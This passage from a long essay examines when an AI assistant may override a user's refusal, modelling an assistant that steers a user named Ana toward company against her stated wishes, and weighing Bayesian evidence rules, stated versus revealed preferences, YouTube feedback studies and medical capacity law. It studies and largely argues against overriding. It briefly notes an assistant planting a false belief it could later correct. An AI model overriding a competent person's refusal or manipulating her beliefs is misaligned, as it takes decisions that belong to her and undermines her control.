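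The kind of signal a person chooses is also informative. In one of their simulations, a person could either correct a robot's path around some lava or switch the robot off. The robot learned more when it took account of the option the person had passed over. If Ana could have adjusted a setting to get fewer invitations but flatly refused instead, the assistant has some reason to think that fewer invitations would not have satisfied her. But when the simulated person picked between the two kinds of signal at random, assuming a deliberate choice badly misled the robot.

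### Which options did she think she had?

The assistant sees what Ana chose but has to guess which options she considered, and that guess can determine whether it overrides her. In the second row of the table, β is 10 and the assistant overrides her because the expected value is +2.0. Suppose there are two ways to draw her out, weekly dinners and an evening class, and that both would be worth +10 to her or both −20. If the assistant assumes that she considered and rejected both, the probability that she would refuse falls to 0.16 if they are good and 0.79 if they are bad. The posterior probability that they are good drops to 0.64, the expected value of either one becomes −0.8, and the assistant complies. That conclusion is based partly on her having rejected the class, which she can't have done if she had never heard of it.

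Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from assuming the wrong set of options in simulations on four 20-by-20 grids, where a robot heads for a goal past patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and the robot inferred what the person valued while assuming a different set. Regret was the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true set. They sorted the errors into five classes, according to how the two sets overlapped and whether the best route was available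 to the person. The median regret was zero in every class. They also prove that the errors cancel out on average if either set is equally likely to be the true one or the assumed one, and the person would choose the same route from both.

Most of the harm came from one class, in which the robot wrongly believed that the best route was open to the person and did not know about some routes that were open. Regret in that class averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7, while it never exceeded 1.7 in the two most similar classes. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes and took the least bad one. Every alternative the robot considered was better, so it inferred that the person liked walking a long way through lava, when the opposite was true.

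Something similar could happen to Ana before she ever refuses. Suppose she puts up with the dinners because she believes she would otherwise lose the assistant. If the assistant thinks she could have said no and kept it, it will conclude that she enjoys company. When she later refuses, it will weigh her refusal against a higher prior that she does.

These simulations are limited evidence about people because Freedman and colleagues mostly drew the choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They tentatively suggest assuming that the person had many options, because that makes the worst class of error less likely. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) instead recommend assuming that the person had few options. In their example, someone steering a robot arm tries to carry coffee upright but spills some despite their best efforts. A robot that overestimates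 the person's skill infers that they want the coffee spilled, whereas one that underestimates their options at worst learns nothing.

The two recommendations fit different situations. Assuming a larger set tends to help when the best option was open to the person, and can mislead when it was not. But learning nothing is a safe worst case only for a robot without a strong prior. Ana's assistant would keep its prior of 0.9 and override her, as it would if it assumed too much noise.

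### Did she mean it, and does saying it twice count twice?

Ana may have thought about her life and settled on a policy, or she may have had a bad evening and wanted the assistant to stop talking. Drawing conclusions from her exact wording makes sense only if she chose it by considering what the assistant would conclude from it.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is literal or pedagogic. A literal person pursues the goal, while a pedagogic person acts to teach the robot what the goal is. Suppose a robot sees someone keep to the pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A pedagogic person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic concludes firmly that it isn't. A literal person might have taken either route, so a robot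 that assumes the person is literal draws a weaker conclusion.

Milli and Dragan prove that when a person and a robot share the same payoff, a robot that interprets a pedagogic person literally never does worse than one that interprets a literal person pedagogically. They then tested both interpretations on data from 60 people who had moved through grids of safe and dangerous tiles, some of them knowing that a learner would see their route. The literal interpretation did slightly better even for the people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. Moving across tiles is very different from speaking, but the result is a reason not to infer much from what Ana didn't say. Milli and Dragan also found that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still support worse inferences about their goals, so even an assistant that predicts Ana's refusals accurately may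 misunderstand them.

Repeated refusals raise a related problem. Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their likelihoods, which is correct if the signals are independent given the person's true values. Under that assumption, with β at 10, a second refusal lowers the posterior from 0.73 to 0.46 and the value of acting from +2.0 to −6.3. Even the assistant with a prior of 0.99 would no longer act, because its value of acting falls from +7.7 to −2.2.

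Independence here means that Ana's errors are drawn afresh each time she speaks. If she refuses twice because of the same bad party, the second refusal adds almost no evidence, and any mistake in her gloomy expectations affects both refusals. But an assistant that treats every repeated refusal this way could keep overriding someone who has objected ten times. Complaining again to a system that ignored the first complaint is a choice that takes effort, so the tenth refusal probably adds more evidence than this treatment allows, though how much more is another assumption that Ana can't see.

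### Whether it is hers to decide

A better choice set and noise level help the assistant work out whether Ana is right, but the objection from authority is that this was never the assistant's question to settle. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, imagines a competent patient who needs a feeding tube after a stroke, understands the risks and benefits, and refuses the operation. His doctor takes the refusal seriously, weighs it against everything else and operates anyway. Groll regards this as a paradigm case of paternalism, even though the doctor considered the patient's will.

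Groll distinguishes two ways in which a person's will can be decisive. It is substantively decisive when it outweighs the other considerations, and structurally decisive when it settles the matter without having to outweigh them. He thinks an incompetent patient's wishes still count, but play a different role from a competent patient's. On this view, the assistant goes wrong in all three rows of the table. Even with β at 5, where it complies, it does so only because Ana's words moved the estimate far enough.

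If Ana learned that her next refusal might fail because a software update changed β, she would have reason to care why the assistant leaves her alone. This would be true even if, as a defender of weighing might answer, she now cares about being left alone and not about the assistant's reasons.

The evidence model also makes no adjustment when nobody has refused yet. Groll describes a man in debt whose friend secretly pays the debt down before it has occurred to him that anyone might. She isn't acting against any wish of his, but Groll still considers her paternalistic. An assistant that began steering Ana before she thought to object would have no refusal to update on, so its +7 would not change.

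In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch separates two concerns that help explain the disagreement. Non-alienation means living in line with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the final say. An accurate estimate of Ana's ideal preferences might serve non-alienation, but it can't give her sovereignty, because the assistant still has the final say.

The Bayesian can reply by including the value of being obeyed in U. Enoch argued in 2020 that, other things being equal, autonomy itself makes a life better, and that a life is more autonomous the more control the person has. If so, overriding Ana makes her life worse in one respect, however it affects her evenings, and an assistant that leaves this out has miscalculated. Suppose this loss is v points. The assistant subtracts v after the update, because the loss occurs only if it acts against a refusal.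 If v is 3, the second row of the table falls from +2.0 to −1.0 and the assistant complies. In the third row, it complies only if v is above 7.7.

This fixes the examples but has three drawbacks. The designer has to choose v or have the assistant infer it, and Ana can't check it any better than she could check β. A large enough estimated gain outweighs any finite penalty v, and an infinite v turns the design into a constraint. Once the assistant promotes Ana's control as one good among others, it also has a reason to override her today to prevent several overrides later, a trade Nozick rejected.

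The reply also makes authority depend on harm. If v measures how much being overridden harms Ana, the assistant might reasonably infer a low v for someone who rarely complains about it. But a person who doesn't much mind being overruled still has the right to decide. Under this reply, people who had grown used to others deciding for them would get the least protection.

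## Combining what people say with what they do

Suppose Ana says "leave me as I am" and then, over the next few weeks, keeps looking up social clubs. A weighing design can put both signals into one model. The refusal and the searches depend on the same unknown, U, the value to her of being steered out of her solitary habits, but each has its own noise level and its own bias. Noise covers errors that vary from one occasion to the next, while a bias pushes every statement, or every choice, in the same direction. With s for statements and c for choices, β for the noise level and b for the bias,

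P(refuse | U) = 1/(1 + exp((U + b_s)/β_s))

P(search | U) = 1/(1 + exp(−(U + b_c)/β_c))

If neither signal is biased and β_s is 5, the refusal alone leaves the expected value of steering Ana at −4.3, as before. Looking up a club doesn't commit her to anything, so the assistant might treat her searches as much noisier than her refusal and set β_c to 20. On any given evening, she would search with probability 0.62 if the change would be good for her and 0.27 if it would be bad. One search raises the probability that the change is good from 0.52 to 0.72 and the expected value to +1.5, so the assistant steers her despite her refusal.

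The assistant should also count the evenings when she doesn't search. One such evening lowers the expected value back to −3.0, but a search log records only searches, so a careless designer could easily leave the other evenings out.

A bias in her choices matters just as much. If advertisements for clubs keep appearing on her screen, she may search as if the change were worth 20 points more than it is, and the log entry will look the same as one for an unbiased search. The probability of a search is then 0.82 if the change is good and 0.50 if it is bad. After the refusal and one search, the expected value is −0.8, so the assistant complies.

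### Scale factors and hypothetical bias

Economists have combined these two kinds of evidence for decades. Surveys can cover a railway line that doesn't exist yet, but people often don't do what they said they would, which economists call hypothetical bias. Records of actual trips avoid this problem but cover only existing lines.

Around 1990, the travel demand researchers Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed a way to estimate one set of tastes from both what people say and what they do. In the noisily rational model, doubling every value and doubling the noise leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the data can identify only values divided by noise. If both sources reflect the same tastes, the two sets of estimates should differ only by a constant multiple, called the scale factor, which measures how noisy one source is relative to the other.

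Suppose each extra minute lowers a route's score by 0.06 and each extra pound lowers it by 0.30 in people's actual trips, while the figures in their survey answers are 0.03 and 0.15. A minute is worth 20 pence in both, so the tastes match and the survey answers are twice as noisy. But if the survey figure for a pound were 0.05, a minute would be worth 60 pence in the survey and 20 pence in actual trips, and no single scale factor could reconcile the two. People may care less about price in a survey because they don't have to pay it.

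The method therefore needs some tastes to be the same in both sources. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) notes that Morikawa's later work and similar studies restrict how far the tastes behind statements can differ from those behind choices. A scale factor also corrects only for noise, so if Ana's statements all make company sound 10 points worse than it is for her, rescaling them doesn't remove the error.

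### Why more data does not settle the weights

Suppose the assistant watches Ana for years, somehow learns both noise levels, and establishes beyond doubt that she talks as if the change were worth −8 and searches as if it were worth +4. It then knows that

U + b_s = −8 and U + b_c = +4

These two equations have three unknowns. Perhaps her searches are unbiased, U is +4, and her statements are 12 points too negative. Or perhaps her statements are unbiased, U is −8, and her searches are 12 points too positive. Or U could be −2, with her statements 6 points too negative and her searches 6 points too positive. All three explanations predict the same statements and searches, so observing more of either can't show which is right.

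A Bayesian assistant can still estimate U, but the estimate depends on what it assumes about the biases. Suppose it initially treats every value of U as equally likely and assumes each bias comes from a bell curve centred on zero. If the curves are equally wide, it estimates U at −2 and complies. If it assumes the curve for statements is twice as wide, her choices get four times the weight of her statements, the estimate becomes +1.6, and it overrides her. More evidence usually reduces a prior's influence, but the prior over the biases keeps its full influence however long the assistant watches.

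The term "hypothetical bias" assumes that the whole discrepancy between what people say and what they do comes from what they say. That's reasonable when forecasting how many people will take a train, because the goal is to predict what people do. But Ana's assistant is trying to estimate what would be good for her, and neither her words nor her searches measure that directly. Calibration would show which to trust more, but it is as hard here as it was for the noise level.

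### Using statements to interpret choices

Méango and colleagues use statements differently, in a way that doesn't require them to be accurate. They want to know how a circumstance, such as poor health, affects people's actual decisions, such as whether to keep working. Comparing people in good and poor health can mislead, because the two groups may also differ in how much they like work.

In a simplified example of the method, half of a population is keen on working and half is reluctant, but 80% of those in poor health are reluctant. In that group, 70% of the keen people and 20% of the reluctant people work, so 30% work overall. If the whole population were in poor health, 45% would work, because half would be keen. An economist can't observe keenness, but a survey taken beforehand can ask people how likely they would be to work in different states of health. If the keen answer "95%" for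 poor health and the reluctant answer "60%", both groups exaggerate, but the economist can still tell them apart.

In general, with D for the decision, X for the circumstance and P for the stated probabilities, the average decision if everyone faced circumstance x is

μ(x) = ∫ E[D | X = x, P = p] dF_P(p)

For each set of answers p, the economist finds the average decision of the people who gave those answers and actually faced x. They then average these results, weighting each by how common that set of answers is in the whole population. This works if the same traits drive both the answers and the decisions, and if people with different traits give different answers. It fails if, say, reluctant people are embarrassed and give the same answers as keen people.

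The formula needs matched data, in which the economist sees the same people's answers and decisions. When the two come from different samples, Méango and colleagues can derive only a range for μ(x). In one simulation, choices alone put it between 0.29 and 0.79. Adding unmatched survey answers and each person's gender narrowed the range to between 0.41 and 0.74, and two further assumptions narrowed it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

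They also applied the method to Americans aged 50 to 65. What people said implied that poor health would raise the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual choices implied a smaller effect, and the combined estimates were close to those from actual choices. If the method's assumptions hold, hypothetical bias distorted the results more than hidden differences between people did.

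Ana's assistant has matched data, since it sees both her words and her searches. It could learn from many users that people who say "I should get out more" and look up a club often join one, while people who say "leave me as I am" and look up the same club rarely do. Ana's search would then be weaker evidence than in the first model, where a search means the same thing whatever the person has said.

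A single refusal, however, is a very crude survey answer. Méango and colleagues show that when answers come only in broad ranges, even matched statements barely narrow the result without extra assumptions, for example that people who state a higher probability of doing something are also more likely to do it. They are also estimating what people would do, so an assistant that correctly predicted that Ana would join a club if it pushed her still wouldn't know whether it should push her.

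### How well each signal predicts

In the lottery experiment described earlier, Ellis and Huang found that an agent given a subject's choices predicted 74% of the subject's later choices, while an agent given the subject's written instructions predicted 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the subject predicted 65%, so the instructions improved prediction about two thirds as much as the choices did.

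Two observed choices were enough to match the instructions, but only if they were informative. With two easy questions, where one lottery was clearly or much better, the agent reached only 68%. Two hard questions did as well as the instructions, and so did two questions designed to reveal departures from standard decision theory. One such departure is to prefer a certain prize to a larger one that is only likely, then switch when both become less likely by the same proportion. Subjects who showed none of these departures conveyed their preferences about equally well in words and in choices. For those who showed all four that the experiment could detect, the advantage of choices over words was about six points larger, possibly because their preferences were harder to describe.

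The choice-based and instruction-based agents disagreed on 25% of the questions. Each question had only two possible answers, so exactly one agent was right in each disagreement. The three-point gap in accuracy therefore implies that the choice-based agent was right in about 56% of them, which is weak evidence for a general rule of favoring choices over instructions.

Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both kinds of information. When the two conflicted, the agent followed the written instructions 67% of the time running on Claude Opus 4.5 and 49% of the time on GPT-5.4. They suggest that the difference comes from training, since Anthropic's methods explicitly prioritise users' stated goals, but they did not test this explanation. If the difference extends to refusals, which the experiment didn't include, a developer who changes the underlying model could unintentionally change how much weight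 the agent gives Ana's words.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied a less artificial setting. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants said how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them in an AI's answers. The participants then held several conversations. Up to four language models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated answers from 21 models.

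Length, which the survey had not asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. Chen and colleagues also measured the qualities people had said they valued from the text, for example by counting cautious phrases as a sign of safety. With these measures, the average effect of a stated priority on ratings was 0.08 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

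Much of the apparent gap between what people said and what they chose may have come from poor measurement of the qualities they named, rather than from people not knowing what they want. When Chen and colleagues instead measured each quality by how other participants perceived the models, the average effect rose to 0.93. For example, people who gave creativity a high priority favoured models that others found creative. When the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, the effect disappeared. Wording was a poor measure of safety, since cautious phrases had almost no relation to how safe people thought an answer was. Ana's assistant could make the same mistake if it counted every search for a club as a sign that she wanted company.

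Concrete requests were more informative than stated priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, while their relative priorities had no detectable relationship to how much length mattered to them. These estimates are rough because the software that searched the feedback for such requests missed most of them. Still, a refusal is closer to "make it shorter" than to "I value creativity", because it asks the system to do or not do something. But "leave me as I am" is unusually broad for a request, so the evidence would apply better to a narrower refusal such as "no more dinner invitations".

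Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A model that ignored individual differences was right 65.8% of the time. Neither people's stated priorities nor weights learned from their own ratings in other conversations detectably improved on this. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general gained 1.11. Participants differed in stable ways, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate how. So the advantage of choices in the lottery experiment may not extend far beyond it, since the choices to be predicted there closely resembled those the agent had already seen.

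### The "not interested" button

Recommender systems have combined statements and behaviour on a large scale for years. YouTube's recommendations depend on what people have watched, but users can also press "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", which are small refusals.

In 2022, Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reported the largest independent experiment on these controls. Between December 2021 and June 2022, Mozilla collected about 568 million YouTube recommendations from 22,722 volunteers, whose browsers had an extra "Stop Recommending" button for rejecting a video. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five groups. In the control group, the button sent nothing to YouTube, and in each of the other four it sent a different kind of feedback. Mozilla then used a machine learning model of video similarity to check whether later recommendations resembled the rejected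 videos.

"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, disliking it prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video, reported that the rate of bad recommendations was 39% in the control group and 22% with the most effective option. Tubefilter described these figures as shares of participants, but Mozilla calculated the rate over pairs of videos.

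Removing a video from the history takes away evidence of behaviour, whereas "Not interested" adds a statement. In Mozilla's data, removing the video worked more than twice as well as "Not interested", though not as well as refusing the whole channel.

YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood its systems. According to 9to5Google, a technology news site, a spokesperson said the controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This is partly a dispute about what a refusal covers. One of Mozilla's volunteers asked for no more firearm videos and soon got more of them. If YouTube took the request to be about one video, it complied, but the volunteer probably meant more than that.

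*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) later reported very different results for the same button. In August 2022, 140 simulated users each watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then tried 40 times to get rid of that topic using a single method. "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average, deleting videos from the history removed 77%, and "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%. The channel button almost always removed the rejected channels, but other channels on the same topic remained. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video, so a refusal on one page did not reliably carry over to another.

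The difference may be because Mozilla's volunteers kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected, which Liu and colleagues mention as a limitation of that study. The simulated users who pressed "Not interested" otherwise only refreshed the homepage, so their behaviour never contradicted their clicks. If so, YouTube's system worked like a weighing design in which a refusal succeeds as long as the person's behaviour agrees with it. But the simulated users could also repeat their refusal up to 40 times, and their histories contained little besides the unwanted topic. Either could account for much of the gap. Both studies describe YouTube in 2022, and the platform may have changed the controls since.

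Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults and estimated that 44% of adult users in the United States didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. A system that treats an unpressed button as acceptance would misread those people, just as Freedman and colleagues' robot misread the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts.

### Does better prediction mean that choices should win?

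Even granting these complications, someone could argue that if choices predict better, a system should follow them when they conflict with words. The lottery experiment offers some support for a weaker claim, that past choices are a good way to fill gaps in a person's instructions. A traveller who has always paid extra to avoid long layovers probably wants to avoid one now, and an agent that acts on this isn't overriding anything the traveller said.

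A refusal is different because the person has addressed the point. Neither experiment tested such refusals. Both also scored the signals by how well they predicted people's later choices or ratings, which favours past behaviour of the same kind. Statements might well have been the better predictor if the experiments had tested what people would say a month later.

Accurately predicting what people do also doesn't show that they want to do it. Suppose a man tells a betting app to stop sending him offers and then opens every offer it sends. A model trained on his clicks could predict the next one almost perfectly, and the stronger his compulsion, the more accurate the model would be. That accuracy is no reason to keep sending the offers. The model can predict his clicks without distinguishing between wanting to bet and being unable to stop, because both lead to the same clicks.

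Sometimes, though, behaviour is the better evidence of what someone wants. Someone who is ashamed of being lonely might tell an assistant to leave them alone, then privately search for clubs, and the searches would reflect their wishes more accurately. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when they are biased towards immediate rewards or say what they think others want to hear. Before discounting either signal, an assistant needs some reason to think that signal is distorted in this case, and an average difference in predictive accuracy isn't one.

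When Ana refused, she told the assistant what not to do. She didn't predict her own behaviour, so she can join a club next week without contradicting herself. A test that scores statements by how well they forecast behaviour would still count her refusal as a mistake if she joined.

The first model could not represent this because it used one number, U, for two different things. Let C be the value to Ana of having more company, and S the additional value, positive or negative, of the assistant steering her towards it. Her searches are evidence about C, while her refusal is evidence about C + S. If C is +4 and S is −12, she will search as if company were worth +4 and refuse as if being steered towards company were worth −8. In the first model, +4 and −8 seemed to require a bias of 12 points somewhere, but now neither signal is biased.

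Ana's words and searches can't prove this explanation either, since it fits them no better than the others do. But it doesn't require her to be wrong about anything, and the assistant can use it to help her under any of the three designs. When she looks up a club, the assistant can tell her which evenings it meets and let her decide whether to go.

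## Treating the refusal as a presumption that can be defeated

A designer can build the presumption design by requiring more certainty before an override, or by limiting the kinds of ground that justify one.

### Raising the bar

Let p be the posterior probability that the change would be good for Ana. With her original numbers, the plain evidence rule permits an override when 10p − 20(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3. A threshold rule replaces 2/3 with a higher figure, such as 0.95. A threshold of 0.95 has the same effect as using the plain evidence rule but counting a wrongful override as a loss of 190 instead of 20, since 0.95 × 10 = 0.05 × 190.

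In the case where the assistant's prior was 0.99 and its posterior was 0.92, it overrides Ana's refusal under the plain evidence rule but complies under the threshold rule. With β at 5, the assistant would need a prior of more than 0.994 to override her under the threshold rule, compared with about 0.94 under the plain rule. If its probabilities are accurate, no more than one override in 20 under the threshold rule will be wrong on average, which is at least a limit Ana can understand.

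However, a fixed bar doesn't adjust to the size of the stakes. A bar of 0.95 is right only when the possible loss is 19 times the possible gain. If the change could bring Ana a gain of 1 or a loss of 20, the plain evidence rule would require a probability above 0.952, so the bar that was meant to be higher would be slightly more permissive. The designer should therefore also require a positive expected value.

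The bar also does little to stop an assistant that is confident but wrong. With a prior of 0.999, the assistant would still override Ana. If the decision is hers, it is hard to see why she should lose it when software calculates a 96% chance that she is mistaken.

### Limiting what counts

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating a reason for a belief. Suppose a wall looks red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a reliable friend's word that the wall is white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, such as the discovery that a red lamp is shining on the wall. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

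"You would be happier with company" is a rebutting defeater for Ana's refusal because it is a reason against following it. If she refused because she mistakenly thought the assistant would show her calendar to strangers, that mistake undercuts the refusal, since she may have been objecting to something the assistant never planned to do. Duress and incapacity also undercut it. Under a presumption with a closed list of defeaters, these undercutting grounds can void a refusal, but the claim that she would be happier can't.

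If a flaw in Ana's reasons voids her refusal, the assistant should ask her again, because it still does not have her permission. In the Bayesian model, a completely undercut refusal is equally likely whether the change is good or bad, so the probability that the change is good returns to the prior of 0.9 and the expected value to +7. An assistant that then went back to the plain evidence rule would steer Ana as soon as it found the flaw.

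Pollock's distinction concerns beliefs. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a similar one for actions, using the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, a man promises his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when deciding about the boy's education. If the man pays for a private school, he can't leave his job to write a book. That is still a reason against the school, but his promise is a reason not to act on it. Likewise, the assistant can keep believing that Ana would be happier with company but may not steer her for that reason, however large the benefit. This is close to what Groll means by a will that is structurally decisive.

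A constraint rules out an action, whereas an exclusionary reason rules out some of the reasons for taking it. Ana's refusal plausibly excludes reasons concerning her own good. Whether it also excludes the needs of her father, who depends on her visits, is less clear, so the designer has to specify which reasons the refusal excludes.

Someone who favours weighing could object that the list is arbitrary, because a mistake about the calendar can void Ana's refusal but a mistake about how much she would enjoy the dinners can't. The best answer is probably that the mistake about the calendar casts doubt on whether she refused what the assistant was offering. The mistake about enjoyment shows at most that she refused something good, and a right to refuse only bad things wouldn't be worth much. To keep the list closed, "misinformation" should cover facts Ana can check, such as the cost of the dinners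 or who will attend, but not forecasts of her feelings.

### A procedure for Ana's assistant

1. The assistant stops the refused activity and records what Ana said, along with what it had told her beforehand.
2. It looks for signs of misinformation, duress or incapacity. Its estimate that she would benefit doesn't count as a sign of any of them.
3. If it suspects misinformation, it sends her all the corrections in a single message, with sources and no recommendation, and asks whether she still refuses.
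4. If it suspects duress or incapacity, it refers the question to someone outside the system. For duress, this could be a friend she named in advance. For incapacity, it should be a qualified assessor. The assistant reports what it observed but doesn't make the finding.
5. The refusal stays in force during these checks. In an emergency, the person responsible may authorise a temporary, reversible step to prevent serious harm.
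6. If Ana repeats her refusal after the correction, it stands. The assistant can't use the same ground again without new evidence.
7. If the assessor confirms that Ana can't make the decision and won't soon regain the ability, a person with authority to act for her decides, starting from her earlier instructions.

Suppose Ana thinks each dinner costs £40, when the dinners are free. The assistant tells her so, and she again says "leave me as I am". Her refusal evidently did not depend on her mistake about the price, so it is final.

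Putting all the corrections in one message prevents the assistant from wearing her down with a new fact each week. But an assistant that controls what she reads could still plant a false belief and correct it later.

### Capacity to refuse treatment

Medicine already uses a presumption of this kind. Doctors must ultimately defer to patients who have enough mental capacity to make the decision in question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. Schwan's *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* lists four abilities that make up this capacity: understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's situation, reasoning about the options and communicating a choice. Capacity is specific to each decision, so a patient may be able to choose between medicines but not decide about surgery.

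Schwan imagines two cancer patients, Jill and Jack, who both choose chemotherapy over palliative care. Jill has all four abilities. Jack can't understand how much time the chemotherapy might give him or appreciate how much he would suffer. Schwan thinks Jill's choice should settle her treatment but Jack's should not settle his, and is unsure what the doctors should do for Jack without knowing more.

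Many people fail these tests. Schwan cites an analysis in which 26% of medical inpatients and 2.8% of healthy elderly adults lacked capacity, and doubts that all of the 2.8% were unable to make autonomous decisions. One of Schwan's examples is Dilara, who has moderate dementia and can't understand even the basic details of dialysis. She refuses it because she wants her blood to stay in her body. Schwan argues that her refusal is still an exercise of self-government, and that forcing dialysis on her would violate her sovereignty even if it were justified overall.

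Schwan therefore rejects the common view that autonomy matters only when a patient has capacity. On Schwan's account, capacity matters because a capable patient's choice is likely to fit her deep commitments, so doctors who give her the final say will probably also help her live by them. When a patient lacks capacity, giving her the final say can conflict with helping her live by her commitments, but both still matter.

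If Schwan is right, a finding of incapacity should weaken a refusal's authority but not eliminate it. Saving Dilara's life might be a strong enough reason to override her refusal, but it is much harder to think of a comparable reason for sending Ana to dinner parties.

### Should the standard rise with the stakes?

Bioethicists typically hold that a patient needs more of these abilities when more depends on the decision. A slightly confused patient might be capable of refusing a vitamin but not an emergency operation. Schwan notes that some also set a higher standard when the patient chooses the riskier option. The same patient could then be capable of accepting an operation but not of refusing it.

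Schwan objects that nobody thinks a person's ability to decide autonomously changes with the stakes. One way to meet this objection is to keep the required ability fixed and vary how certain the assessor must be that the patient has it. Let c be the probability that she has capacity, H the cost of deferring to her if she lacks it and W the cost of overriding her if she has it. Deferring has the lower expected cost when

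c > H/(H + W)

If W is 20 and H is 5, the assessor should defer when c is above 0.2. If W stays at 20 but H is 180, the assessor should defer only when c is above 0.9. The patient's abilities and the definition of capacity are the same in both cases.

This is reasonable when the harm is clear, such as when a patient will die without dialysis. In Ana's case, H would be the assistant's own estimate of what she loses by refusing company. The assistant would then demand more proof of capacity the more it believed in its plan, which would bring back the consideration that the closed list excluded. A designer who wants the standard to vary should set it in advance for each kind of decision, using harms that an outsider can recognise without a model of Ana's preferences.

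### Advance directives and dementia

An advance directive records a patient's instructions for a time when they can no longer decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox legal view is that whoever decides for the patient should follow a directive if there is one, otherwise try to work out what the patient would have chosen, and, if that is impossible, act in the patient's best interests.

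*Interrogating the limits of precedent autonomy* (2025) sets out the conditions for a binding advance refusal under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales. An adult must make the refusal while they have capacity, and it must specify the treatment and the circumstances in which it applies. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must also be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk.

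"Leave me as I am" would fail this test because it specifies neither an act nor the circumstances. Ana shouldn't need a witness to turn down a dinner, but her assistant could help her write a refusal that is harder to override: "Do not arrange social events for me unless I ask, even if you think I am lonely." The last clause, like the statement about risk to life, shows that the person refusing anticipated the most likely reason for overriding the refusal.

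The hardest cases arise when the person changes after writing the directive. The encyclopedia describes a woman who identifies with her intellect and directs doctors not to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect, but she enjoys gardening and music. Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that decisions should serve the patient as she is now, since present decisions can't affect the past. She also argued that after such a drastic psychological change, the patient may not be the same individual who wrote the directive.

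Ronald Dworkin defended the earlier wishes in 1993. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests in the success of what one values. A person can still have critical interests after losing awareness of them. Dworkin thought it makes sense to spare the woman an existence she considered degrading, just as it makes sense to preserve a dead sailor's beloved boat for his sake. In his view, her earlier wishes have this authority only if she has lost the ability to act from genuine convictions or a sense of self, not merely the capacity to make one complicated medical decision.

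Agnieszka Jaworska sets the threshold lower. She points out that a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease may still value things, such as her family, even though she is too confused to act on those values, and that someone else can then help her do so. Suppose Ana develops dementia, forgets that she ever valued solitude, and asks every morning whether her singing group is meeting. If she has lost the ability to run her own life, Dworkin's view favours her old refusal of company. On Jaworska's view, the assistant should help her get to the group if singing with others is something she now values and not just a passing wish. That seems the better result here, although a refusal of life-sustaining treatment is a much harder case.

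In these examples, an illness changed the person. If the assistant had instead steered Ana into loving singing, citing her new values to justify the steering would raise the same problem as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories.

### When an algorithm contradicts a recorded refusal

Most patients leave no usable directive, and their relatives often misjudge what they would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which surrogates misjudged patients' preferences in about a third of cases. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from the survey answers of similar people. They suggested that the estimate could inform discussion, serve as a default that relatives could reject, or serve as a stronger default that only compelling evidence of a conflict with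 the patient's values could override.

Critics objected that patient preference predictors judge patients by what other people want. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, health records and answers to questions about treatment. They intended it for cases without sufficient advance instructions, so a clear refusal would make a prediction unnecessary. They also accepted that patients may care how others infer their preferences, and proposed letting people decline the tool or exclude sources such as old social media posts.

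Two arguments in the later debate could bring predictions into conflict with recorded refusals. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out that directives may be many years old, while a predictor could use data from recent weeks. They also want the predictor to identify treatments that fit the patient's deeper values, even ones the patient would have refused. For example, they think a patient shouldn't go without intravenous medicine just because a morbid fear of needles would have stopped them from consenting.

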